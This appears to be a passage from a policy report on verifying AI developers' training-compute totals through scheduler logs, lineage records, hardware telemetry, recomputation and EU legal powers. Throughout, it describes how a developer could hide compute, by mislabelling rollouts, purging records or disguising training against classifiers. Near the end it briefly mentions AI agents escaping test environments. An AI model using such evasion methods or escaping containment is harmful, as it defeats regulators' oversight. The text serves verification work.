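### From the released weights back to the jobs

An auditor could use these records to reconstruct a model's training compute in five steps:

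1. Confirm that the logged hours add up to the installed capacity. Multiply the number of chips by the hours in each month, and account for all of them as jobs, idle time or repairs.
2. Start from the released weights and trace the lineage record backwards. Find the checkpoint and datasets that produced them, then whatever produced those, until the trail reaches random starting weights or data from outside the company.
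3. Collect every job that wrote an ancestor checkpoint or a training dataset, whatever its label. Include earlier attempts at runs that crashed and resumed.
4. Remove any permitted exclusions and convert the remaining hours to FLOP.
5. Compare the result with the developer's report, and explain each job that appears in only one of them.

The table shows six jobs from the invented fleet. Each row combines all the restarts of one piece of work. Jobs 1 and 2 make up the 62.5 million hours that the developer booked as training, and jobs 3 and 4 make up its 83.3 million hours of rollouts.

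| Job | Label in the log | Accelerator-hours (millions) | Read | Wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training | 46.9 | Text from outside the company | Checkpoint A |
| 2 | Training | 15.6 | Checkpoint A, maths and coding rollouts | Checkpoint B |
| 3 | Inference | 50.0 | Successive weights from job 2 | Maths rollouts |
| 4 | Inference | 33.3 | Successive weights from job 2 | Coding rollouts |
| 5 | Inference | 120.0 | Checkpoint B | Answers to customers |
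| 6 | Research | 10.0 | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint X, which no later job read |

The fleet's capacity for the year is 876 million hours. The jobs in the log total 762.5 million, which leaves 113.5 million hours idle, or 13%. If the developer had deleted jobs 3 and 4, idle time would appear to be 196.8 million hours, or 22%, and the auditor would want to know why so much of a $1.75 billion fleet was idle. A smaller deletion would be harder to notice. The 27.8 million hours of rollouts that would bring the developer to the threshold are only 3% of capacity, and idle time could easily vary by that much.

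Next, the auditor finds that the released weights have the same fingerprint as checkpoint B. (If the developer had compressed the weights before release, the fingerprints would differ, and she would first need to find the job that compressed them.) Job 2 wrote checkpoint B, starting from checkpoint A and training on the maths and coding rollouts. Job 1 wrote A, and jobs 3 and 4 wrote the rollouts.

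Jobs 2, 3 and 4 used each other's outputs for months, because each batch of rollouts came from a slightly earlier copy of the weights. If the auditor followed every copy, she would return to the same three jobs thousands of times, so she has to list each job only once. She never reaches jobs 5 and 6, which each read one of the model's checkpoints but wrote nothing that went into the released weights.

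None of the four jobs is a permitted exclusion if the rule counts rollouts. Jobs 1 and 2 come to the 9e25 FLOP that the developer reported. At 10% utilisation, the other two add:

Job 3: 50 million × 3,600 × 1e15 × 0.10 = 1.8e25 FLOP

Job 4: 33.3 million × 3,600 × 1e15 × 0.10 = 1.2e25 FLOP

The total is 1.2e26 FLOP, and the two mislabelled jobs account for all of the difference between that and the reported figure. Either job alone would take the developer over the threshold. The result is also less sensitive to utilisation than it may look, because if the 9e25 figure is right, the total stays above 1e26 unless the rollouts ran at less than about 3.3% utilisation.

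The auditor could still miss a job if the lineage record lacks one link. For example, someone might have copied the coding rollouts to a new folder, and job 2's settings might list only the copy. The copying job probably used no accelerators. If she had dropped such jobs from the log to save effort, she could not trace job 2 to job 4. In the Shanghai logs, about 410,000 of the 1.09 million jobs used only ordinary processors.

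She should therefore also work forwards, taking the largest jobs outside the chain and asking what happened to their output. On Kalos, jobs on 256 or more chips used over 96% of the chip time, so a short list would cover nearly all of it. A size limit like this can miss rollouts, because a developer may run each server as a separate job. The invented developer's rollouts would occupy about 29,000 chips over four months, but could appear in the log as some 3,600 eight-chip jobs. Grouping jobs by user, image and output folder before ranking them would bring those servers back together.

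### How published studies decided what jobs were for

Several companies have released logs from their clusters, and the Shanghai study compares its own data centre, Acme, with three earlier ones.

| Log | Operator | Year | Months | Jobs | Chips in the clusters | Average chips per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philly | Microsoft | 2017 | 3 | 113,000 | 2,490 | 1.9 |
| Helios | SenseTime | 2020 | 6 | 3.36 million | 6,416 | 3.7 |
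| PAI | Alibaba | 2020 | 2 | 1.26 million | 6,742 | 0.7 |
| Acme | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2023 | 6 | 1.09 million | 4,704 | 6.3 |

The average for PAI is below one because jobs there could share a chip. Single-chip jobs took more than 68% of PAI's chip time but less than 2% on the Shanghai clusters, so the older logs are a poor guide to a language-model developer's jobs. More recent data looks closer to Kalos, where the average job requested 26.8 chips. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of how long training jobs take to start, covers one week on a single cluster at a large organisation, where users submitted more than 28,000 jobs and requested more than 700,000 chips in total, or about 25 per job.

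Researchers mostly use these logs to improve scheduling or reliability. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), for example, measures the effect of failures on two research clusters at Meta. It hardly matters for work like this if some jobs are mislabeled, but an auditor who uses the published breakdowns has to be more careful about where the categories came from.

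The Shanghai researchers sorted jobs by the division that ran them and by metadata such as job names. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) applied keyword rules to the metadata of an academic cluster to separate training, serving, batch inference and other work. Both methods largely reproduce the labels people gave their jobs. The invented developer could publish a breakdown made this way, and its rollouts would appear under inference. The published shares are decent evidence of how clusters divide their time when nobody has a reason to mislabel jobs, but they don't confirm that the labels are right.

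The categories can also mix types of work with types of model. On Seren, the other Shanghai cluster, pre-training made up 0.9% of jobs and 69.5% of chip time. But Seren has a separate category for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and that category includes those models' pre-training. An auditor who took 69.5% as Seren's total for pre-training would leave that work out. The study also uses labels inconsistently. Its section on failures describes 31,293 tasks on Kalos as "inference", apparently meaning the work it calls evaluation elsewhere.

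The number of chips a job uses is a partial check on its label. Evaluation jobs in Shanghai typically used fewer than four chips and pre-training jobs often used more than 100, so an "evaluation" on 2,000 chips would stand out. Debugging jobs varied widely in size, so "debug" would be a safer label for hiding a training run.

A job's final status doesn't reliably show whether it contributed to a model. On the *SAKURAONE* cluster, cancelled jobs took 73.5% of chip time, because engineers set a generous maximum number of steps and stop a run by hand when it has converged or become unproductive. A successful run can therefore be marked as cancelled, just like an abandoned one.

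Searching the log for particular software has limits too. *OmniPilot* (2026), a study of how to configure model serving, examined the records of 500,000 jobs and found only 903 that looked like the serving program vLLM. The scheduler database did not record which model a job used, and the researchers chose not to read the job scripts for privacy reasons. The low count may mean that few people on the cluster used vLLM, or that the recorded fields didn't mention it. An auditor searching for rollout servers by name would face the same uncertainty.

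Some organisations keep fuller records. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the code, logs and hardware measurements of 500 training jobs from a cluster of 1,024 chips. All 500 jobs shared one codebase of about 40,000 lines. An auditor of such jobs would learn very little from the program's name and would need the settings for each run.

### Missing and misleading records

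By default, Slurm never deletes job records. But a site can set it to delete them after as little as a few hours, according to *slurmdbd.conf*, SchedMD's manual page for the database's settings. Slurm archives the records first only if the site turns that option on. The site can keep totals by account for longer. For the invented developer, those totals would still show 350 million hours of inference, but the auditor could no longer identify the rollouts among those hours.

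Sites have ordinary reasons to delete records, chiefly the size of the database. *Archiving DB data triggers* (Caubet Serrabou, 2023), a support request, describes a site that had set its job records to be archived and deleted after 1,825 days, or five years. Job scripts are often the first candidates for deletion. In *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table?*, Ole (2025) asked SchedMD for a way to delete them separately, mentioning sites where stored scripts had made upgrades take many hours. Slurm 26.05 added this option, according to Ole's *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*. A site can now keep a job's record for years after deleting its script, even though the script is usually better evidence than the record of what the job did.

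A careless export can omit accelerator-hours even when the database is complete. As SchedMD explains, the standard command shows only the latest record of a job that the scheduler put back in the queue. Suppose a job on 10,000 chips ran for 20 days, returned to the queue after a machine failed, and ran for another 10 days. The default output would show 2.4 million accelerator-hours instead of 7.2 million. The command also covers only the current cluster and day unless the user asks for more.

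Long-running services are hard to classify from any scheduler log, because one entry can cover thousands of separate tasks. If jobs 4 and 5 had been a single service, the log would show 153.3 million hours of inference, and the label would be mostly correct. The auditor would need the service's request log, including who sent each request and which weights were used. If the training program had received 22% of the tokens, and all tokens took about the same time to generate, she could assign it 33.3 million hours.

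A developer that uses several cloud suppliers has a separate log from each, with different user names, job numbers and file paths. If a dataset is written at one supplier and used for training at another, only a fingerprint of the dataset or a transfer record would connect the two jobs.

The direction of labelling errors can help tell honest errors from deliberate ones if the errors are independent. Ten independent errors would all lower the training total by chance only about 0.1% of the time, assuming errors are equally likely in either direction. But labelling errors are often related. One script template with the wrong default account could put all 3,600 rollout servers under inference, so thousands of errors in the same direction may come from a single careless decision.

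Developers also have good reasons to keep their logs private. Job names and file paths can reveal unreleased projects, and scripts sometimes contain passwords. A developer could replace each name and path with a code, using the same code every time so that the auditor could still see which job read another's output. *Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads* (2025) describes versions of public cluster logs that omit identifiers, keep only timestamps, durations, chip counts and chip time, and cannot be matched to the original records. An auditor could use such a log to check capacity, but not to trace a model's lineage.

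### Checking a log that the developer controls

The developer runs the scheduler and the database, so the auditor depends on records kept by the company she is auditing. The restrictions in Slurm's editing command offer limited protection, because an administrator with direct database access may be able to change records without using the command.

Preserving records early reduces this problem. Before a large run starts, the developer can turn on script storage, suspend record deletion and begin saving fingerprints of checkpoints and datasets. Script storage has to be on beforehand because nobody can recover a script that Slurm never stored. Fingerprints take up almost no space, so the developer can save them even for intermediate checkpoints that it later deletes. An outsider could also copy the log every month, and comparing two copies would expose any old entry changed between them.

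With a tamper-evident log, the developer can make such changes detectable without handing over the log. Each new entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The developer could recalculate the entire chain to hide this, so it has to give the latest fingerprint to an outsider regularly, perhaps every day. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the jobs. The developer can still make honest corrections by adding new entries, like the one that moved the January research run into the second model's total.

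A tamper-evident log protects entries only after the developer records them. The invented developer charged its rollouts to the serving account when it submitted them, so the log would preserve the wrong label. It would be more useful against a company that started editing old records after a regulator asked questions. An optional Slurm setting can help identify who made a change, since it logs the user, network address and type of every request to the database.

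Suppliers' invoices are valuable evidence because another company produces them. An auditor can compare the chip-hours on each month's invoice with the hours in the log, including idle time. If the invented developer had run its rollouts on rented machines and withheld the logs for them, the invoices would show 83.3 million more chip-hours than the logs, worth about $167 million. If the developer owns the machines, the auditor can use purchase and delivery records to check how many chips the log should cover. Invoices are weaker evidence if the supplier and the developer belong to the same corporate group.

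Comparing the log with the supplier's invoices can't show whether a job is labelled correctly. In the six-job example, the log lists jobs 3 and 4 with the right number of hours, so it matches the invoices. Only the lineage record exposes the wrong labels. The invoices also wouldn't reveal a job that someone started directly on a rented machine, bypassing the scheduler. The supplier would charge for those hours as usual and the log would show them as idle, so the auditor would need measurements from the chips to learn that they had been in use.

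## What hardware measurements can tell apart

Even when a job bypasses the scheduler, the chip draws power, heats up and exchanges data with other chips. Measurements of running hardware, called telemetry, can come from counters inside the chip or from a meter that an auditor attaches to the power supply. Either source can show that a chip was working. Telling whether it was training a model takes more analysis, and telemetry may not show at all whether the chip's output was later used to train one.

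### How training and serving differ physically

When thousands of chips train one model together, they repeat the same step. Each chip runs its share of the data through the model (the forward pass) and works out how the weights should change (the backward pass). The chips then exchange these proposed changes, called gradients, and update the weights. No chip can start the next step until the exchange is finished, so they speed up and slow down together.

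This gives training a rhythm that a power meter can detect. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) describe a cycle of about one second, in which a high-power computing phase is followed by a lower-power communication phase. In their model of a data centre, adapted from research on the stability of electricity grids, the computing phase takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power then falls by about 30%. The rhythm drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, and one overheating chip or congested link can slow the whole run for hours.

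Serving lacks training's regular rhythm because requests arrive at irregular times and the software adds requests to the current batch and removes them at every step. Processing a prompt causes a short burst of power, while generating the answer draws less. Each copy of the model usually runs on a small group of chips, so there is little traffic between servers.

Training also needs more memory per parameter than serving does. Besides the parameters, the chips hold the gradients and the optimiser state, which consists of running averages that determine the size of each update. A common set-up needs about 16 bytes per parameter for training and 2 for serving, so a model with 100 billion parameters would take 1.6 terabytes in training and 200 gigabytes in service. Total memory use is still a poor way to tell the two apart, because serving software usually fills the spare space with intermediate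 results from conversations in progress.

A training job regularly saves a checkpoint with its optimiser state, which for this model would be more than a terabyte. A server that answers customers rarely writes anything that large. But saves may be far apart, so a short measurement could easily miss them.

### Classifying jobs from telemetry

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published data from 3,430 jobs on a cluster at MIT and invited others to identify which of 26 types of neural network each job was running. Seven GPU sensors recorded activity, memory, temperature and power. One of the team's methods reduced a minute of readings to 28 numbers that describe how the sensors varied, separately and together. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then identified the right type of network 93.0% of the time.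 Accuracy fell to 81.8% when the minute came from the start of the job, possibly because many jobs begin by loading data in the same way.

All the labelled jobs were training a model, so the challenge did not test whether measurements can separate training from inference. Nobody tried to disguise a job. The challenge used only data from the GPU sensors, although the wider MIT dataset also records how much data each job wrote to disk, which might reveal checkpoints.

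In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a classifier could distinguish training from other workloads on a chip. They recorded nine standard counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else as training. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty.

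Nearly half of the training runs were disguised as something else. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented 20 families of disguise and improved the classifier after each round. It caught every disguise it had seen examples of. Against unfamiliar disguises it averaged 95.2%, but this fell to between 43% and 87% when the disguise's designer had studied an earlier version of the classifier. The results are therefore less reassuring about new disguises from a developer with time and money to spend.

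Rahman and Tajdari expect energy use to remain a dependable sign of training, because training on a token takes three times as much computation as running the model on it. The comparison works when a model reads text, but writing text uses the chip less efficiently. In the invented fleet, writing a token takes a third as many operations as training on one, but the chip performs them at a quarter of the speed, so writing takes a third longer. The chip draws three-quarters of the power while writing (0.9 kilowatts instead of 1.2), so the energy per token is the same as in training.

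A more basic weakness is that the developer's own software reads the counters and could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent this. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The weight update stood out most because memory speed limits it and the chip draws less power during it.

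Gargiulo and Kulp used a single chip, and their inference runs only processed input text, without generating answers. The 97% figure may therefore not apply to a busy chat service, which spends much of its time generating text.

Kimpson and colleagues studied measurements taken farther from the chip, at a power meter for the whole building. Their method tracks the rhythm of training in power use, even as that rhythm drifts. It caught at least 96% of training runs in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and needs only two meter readings a second. But all the power data came from a simulation in which one large job accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power. The invented developer's training used the equivalent of only 25,000 of its 100,000 chips, which would make the rhythm fainter.

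| Study | Measurement | Main result | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Seven GPU sensors | 93.0% accuracy in naming the network | None tried |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU counters | 98.2% accuracy in detecting training | 43% caught |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one GPU | 97% accuracy across three kinds of work | 48% to 88% caught, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
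| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated building meter | At least 96% of training caught | 27% of five-minute windows caught, or 87% of runs over a day |

Developers can disguise training by imitating the signature of other work, but this slows training or requires more compute. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the only disguise that defeated their method needed 93% to 267% more compute to train a model equally well. If the 93% figure applied to the invented developer, disguising its $125 million of booked training would cost another $116 million.

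Even small error rates matter when an auditor adds up hours. If she applied Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to the 350 million hours booked as inference, a false-alarm rate of 3.06% would flag 10.7 million of them as training:

10.7 million × 3,600 × 1e15 × 0.40 = 1.5e25 FLOP

The compute counted in these false alarms, added to the reported 9e25 FLOP, would put the developer over the 1e26 threshold. Combining readings from the whole length of each job could remove many of the false alarms, unless the classifier consistently misclassified certain kinds of job.

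More shared data would help researchers find such weaknesses. Rahman and Tajdari released their code, and Gargiulo and Kulp released their recordings. One idea under discussion in 2026 is a public archive of telemetry from publicly funded clusters that train open models, with the data labelled as training, inference or non-AI computing. These clusters can supply both reliable labels and data from large runs, which individual researchers rarely can. The archive would help test classifiers, but it would mostly cover organisations that nobody suspects of hiding anything.

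### What a cloud provider can measure

Cloud providers already collect data on the chips they rent to developers, for billing and performance monitoring. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed that regulators use such data to check what developers report. Erben and colleagues divide the useful data by whether it shows the type of work or its size.

The simplest evidence of a workload's type is what the customer rented. Tens of thousands of accelerators with a fast network between them, in use for weeks, suggest a large training run. Measurements from the cluster or from individual servers could support a finer classification. To judge the workload's size, the provider can estimate the capacity of the rented chips, or use records of data traffic to estimate how heavily the chips were used. Erben and colleagues point out that either method gives only an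 upper limit on how much training the customer did.

Like a supplier's invoices, this data is weaker evidence if the developer and the provider belong to the same company. A developer could also divide its work among several providers. The EU would also have difficulty getting legal access to the data, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers voluntarily ask their providers for data that supports their reports.

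The invented developer's rental contract would provide little evidence about the rollouts. If the developer rented one large cluster for everything, each server would have the fast network whether it was training, generating rollouts or answering customers.

### When two purposes share one computation

If a customer and a training program send the same question to the same model on the same kind of server, the chip performs the same operations, uses the same memory and draws the same power. A classifier that labelled both jobs as inference would be correct in the engineering sense, and would match the hypothetical developer's books.

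Even a perfect classifier would expose only some kinds of mislabelling:

| What the job did | Label in the books | What a perfect classifier reports | Does it expose the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated the weights of a released model | Inference | Training | Yes |
| Updated the weights of a released model | Evaluation | Training | Yes |
| Generated rollouts on separate chips | Inference | Inference | No |
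| Trained a model that the developer later released | Research | Training | No, because experiments also train models |

The developer therefore doesn't need an expensive disguise to keep its rollouts out of the total. A building meter would not expose them either, because the developer trains openly on the same fleet and the meter would detect that training anyway. Telemetry would be more useful if the developer generated rollouts and updated weights on the same chips, because it would show training between periods of rollout generation.

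The traffic around the servers is more promising. Suppose the invented developer sent new weights to its rollout servers every 25 minutes, as Prime Intellect did, and its model of 100 billion parameters took up 200 gigabytes. Each eight-chip server would receive an average of:

200 gigabytes / 1,500 seconds = 133 megabytes per second

At 500 tokens a second per chip and about 4 bytes per token, the same server would write only 16 kilobytes of text a second. The incoming weights would be more than 8,000 times as large as the outgoing text. A server for customers also loads weights when it starts up or switches models, so a few large transfers would not prove that the server was used for training. But over four months the rollout servers would receive about 7,000 successive versions of one model, which is hard to explain except as training.

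The rollouts would be much harder to notice. All 3,600 servers together would send about 57 megabytes of text a second to the training cluster, less than half of what a single server received in weights. Where the text goes is better evidence than how much is sent, but it isn't conclusive, because many services store customers' conversations and a developer may or may not train on them later.

The timing of requests might also help distinguish training from serving customers. Customer traffic rises and falls over the day, while a training program can keep its servers busy around the clock and generate many answers to the same prompt at once. A business customer processing a large archive overnight could produce a similar pattern, so timing is better for choosing which servers to examine than for deciding what they were used for.

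An auditor would need network access to measure most of this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on how states could check each other's compliance, proposes network taps, which record a random sample of the data passing between machines. The taps work only if the data is unencrypted or the auditor has the key. Recording all the traffic between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign hardware that often comes in the same package as the chip. Weight updates might be easier to record, because they enter each server from outside.

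### Recomputing a sample of the work

Baker and colleagues think classifying workloads from measurements such as power is too coarse to verify compliance by itself. They suggest that the developer declare what its chips did and let the auditor repeat randomly chosen parts of the work on chips she trusts. For inference, the developer would supply the model, the input and the output. The auditor would then run the model on the input and check that the output matched.

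If the hypothetical developer declared its rollouts as answers from its public model, this test would probably expose the false label, because earlier versions of the weights generated the rollouts. If the developer instead declared the correct version for each rollout, the outputs would match, but the auditor would have a list of thousands of successive versions and could ask why the company needed them.

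She would need to repeat only a small sample of the work. As with random inspections of the chips, 11 checks would usually include at least one of the rollouts. An omission just large enough to bring the developer to the threshold would make up 7.9% of the inference hours, and 37 checks would have about a 5% chance of missing it. This assumes that every inference hour has a declared input and output that she can sample. The checks would also not show whether a correctly declared output later became training data.

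An auditor can start from the training run to check whether inference servers generated its data. To repeat part of the developer's reinforcement learning, she needs the data it used, including the rollouts. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers demonstrate where a sample of their training data came from and, for synthetic data, supply the program that generated it. The auditor could then search the inference servers' declared outputs for the text of the rollouts. A match would link the servers' work to the training run, even if their power use, software and account names all suggested customer service.

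Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because the same program can give slightly different results on different hardware, or even when run twice on the same hardware. Baker and colleagues think developers could eliminate these differences for inference at low cost. Training is harder to reproduce, so the auditor may have to accept an approximate match and work out how much variation is normal.

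The harder problem is that a dishonest developer might construct a record that passes the test without doing the declared work. Researchers have proposed further checks against this, but Baker and colleagues still list detecting deceptive code and data as an open problem.

Recomputation also requires the developer to store customers' prompts and the auditor to handle secret models. Baker and colleagues propose a trusted cluster, a small set of machines that the auditor controls inside a building where the developer can limit what information leaves. The auditor could learn whether the outputs matched without taking the model or the prompts out of the building.

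### Accounting for all the chip time

A developer could defeat random sampling by declaring its customer requests but not its rollouts. Baker and colleagues address this with compute accounting, which compares the total work the chips did with the total the developer has declared and the auditor has verified. If the two totals nearly match, little of the chips' work remains unexplained, so a large undeclared job is unlikely. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to make the comparison.

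One is to count active chip-hours with electricity meters and calculate how many hours the declared work should have taken:

hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

This resembles the earlier comparison of inference hours with tokens served, but here the auditor has verified the declared work and measured the hours herself. She still has to assume a utilisation. Baker and colleagues recommend a high value, so that a developer cannot hide work by running its chips more efficiently than she expects, but a high value can make an honest developer look suspicious. At the true utilisation of 10%, the tokens that the invented developer's customers received account for all 266.7 million serving hours. If the auditor assumed 15%, the same tokens would account for only 177.8 million hours, and the unexplained 88.9 million would exceed the hours spent on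 rollouts.

The auditor could also estimate the number of operations from power and other measurements, but operations per unit of energy depend on the kind of work. In the invented example, the work the developer booked as training used as much electricity as its rollouts but performed three times as many operations. The auditor would therefore have to know what kind of work the chips were doing before she could convert energy into operations. Her total would also include recomputation, which the European Commission lets developers leave out.

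The auditor could also compare each chip's measurements with the pattern expected from its declared work. Rollouts would match the pattern for serving customers, so she would have to confirm that each matching hour was spent serving verified requests.

All three methods have margins of error. Baker and colleagues consider measurement from outside the chip most suitable where a small undeclared fraction would not matter much. The rollouts took 9.5% of the fleet's capacity, so a moderately accurate account could reveal them. The 27.8 million hours that would just reach the threshold are 3.2% of capacity, and detecting them would require a much more precise account.

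### How ready the methods are

Chip counters are available now, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier adds no noticeable load to the chip. A developer could use it to look for training jobs on machines that its own books list as serving customers. An outside auditor could rely on it only if the hardware protected the readings from tampering.

The stronger methods need more work. According to Baker and colleagues, a developer could probably get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. The open problems include predicting how efficiently a given job should run and what pattern of power it should draw. They also include designing suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted clusters, and having skilled attackers test them.

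Precise accounting might require a sensor for every data-centre AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate. As of early 2025, most of these problems were receiving little or no research. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues published in October 2026 addresses part of the sensor problem, since an ordinary meter would be fast enough for it, but they have not yet tested it on power data from a real data centre.

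## Who can obtain the records, and how the tests fit together

An auditor needs invoices, token counts, the scheduler log, the lineage record and possibly access to the servers to find the invented developer's rollouts. As of December 2026, the European Commission has the broadest legal power to ask for such records, but it has not publicly used that power to check a compute total. Most other outsiders either see only spending or have access for another purpose, such as testing whether a model is safe.

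### Investors, suppliers and tax authorities

The public learns little beyond the size of some companies' chip fleets. Erben and colleagues note that Meta announced it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. That figure helps set an upper limit on Meta's training compute but doesn't show how Meta uses the chips. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company can't publish because it is commercially sensitive.

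Investors in Anthropic can also see what it owes its suppliers. A Wall Street Journal report on the prospectus, quoted by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, puts the company's cloud contracts at $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft. Anthropic must pay these sums "regardless of actual usage". Payments under such contracts are good evidence of how much capacity a company reserved, but not of how much it used.

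A financial auditor can ask for scheduler records if the company uses them to divide its compute bill. But her opinion covers only the accounts, so she has no duty to check a compute figure that isn't in them.

Cloud suppliers hold billing and performance data, but their contracts usually limit what they can disclose about customers. Erben and colleagues describe a "know your customer" scheme, modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering checks, in which suppliers would identify anyone with access to more than a set amount of compute. The regulator would learn who rented the invented developer's chips and what the developer said they were for. That stated purpose would be another label, which the supplier might be unable to verify.

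Tax authorities may hold better evidence of purpose. Companies must meet the tests for the US research credit separately for each product or process they are developing, so a developer claiming the credit for rollouts would have to connect them to a particular model, and the tax authority can examine the records behind the claim. But US law keeps tax returns confidential, with limited exceptions, and a tax examiner has no reason to ask whether the same hours appear in a compute report.

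### What the European Commission can demand

*Article 91* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires and for "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. Erben and colleagues explain that the documentation must include the compute used to train the model and the training time. The Commission can also make these requests to developers below the threshold of 1e25 FLOP, so a developer can't avoid them by reporting a low figure.

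The wording is broad enough to cover a scheduler log or lineage record if the Commission needs one to check the total. It could also cover planning documents. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify the Commission just before a large run starts and describe the chips allocated to each phase of training and the utilisation they expect. A plan that assigned 29,000 chips to rollouts would be hard to reconcile with a later report that those chips had served customers.

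The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough. Under the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may receive source code, model weights, the same access as employees, and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. The regulation does not name training clusters, scheduler logs or accounts. In the invented fleet, access to the hosting infrastructure would help because the rollouts ran on serving machines. But the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and a developer could object that evaluating a model does not include auditing its cluster, an argument nobody has yet tested.

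The Commission has five years to impose a fine for a breach. Each formal step in an investigation restarts the period, up to a total of ten years. A company that deletes job records after five years, as one Slurm site planned to, could therefore still be fined after losing the best evidence in its defence.

According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the maximum fine for ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For the invented developer, 3% of its $2 billion in revenue is $60 million.

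The Commission sent its first requests in late August 2026. Mondaq describes one set on safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and another on copyright and summaries of training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the published descriptions mentions compute records.

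On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission would be less likely to hear about an understated compute total unless an employee came forward, because there is no victim who might complain, as there is when another company's servers are attacked.

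Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office has launched a reporting tool for whistleblowers, and EU law protects employees who use it from retaliation. An engineer whose manager told her to leave the rollouts under the serving account could provide evidence of intent, which the scheduler log doesn't record.

### Embedded evaluators and state audits

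In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work in their offices with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began in October with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

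Those limits would affect a compute audit. Without the architecture, METR could not calculate how many operations a token takes, but it could still use the hardware formula. Without customer data, it could not repeat a sample of the work on the serving machines, but it might still obtain a total token count. Anthropic says it gives evaluators deep access because it can't publish sensitive information, so METR may well see compute figures. But METR's task is to assess risk, and neither company has announced that anyone will check a training total.

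OpenAI named four assessors in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company gives them model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and other internal resources, depending on the evaluation. METR will study alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. That work brings METR close to the rollouts. Checkpoints and training data make up much of a lineage record, but the evaluators would still need the scheduler log to calculate compute hours.

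The other assignments are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months on whether models try to undermine control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If compute were mislabelled, those messages could be the best evidence of whether a manager knew. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised (*OpenAI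 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

Evaluators may also be unable to publish what they find. At the start of October, both companies were still seeking significant control over publication to protect trade secrets, according to The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic has since agreed that it cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest access tier need its approval to publish.

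From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will provide for independent audits of large developers. Because it is a safety law, the auditors will probably concentrate on safety procedures. The law also covers only developers with models above 1e26 FLOP. The invented developer reports 9e25, so by its own figures it needs no audit, and nobody examines the records that would show its model is above the threshold.

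A lawsuit can uncover more, because a court can order a company to hand over internal messages. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but ITPro describes the case as being about loss of control over AI agents and doesn't mention compute reporting.

### When a company's own records disagree

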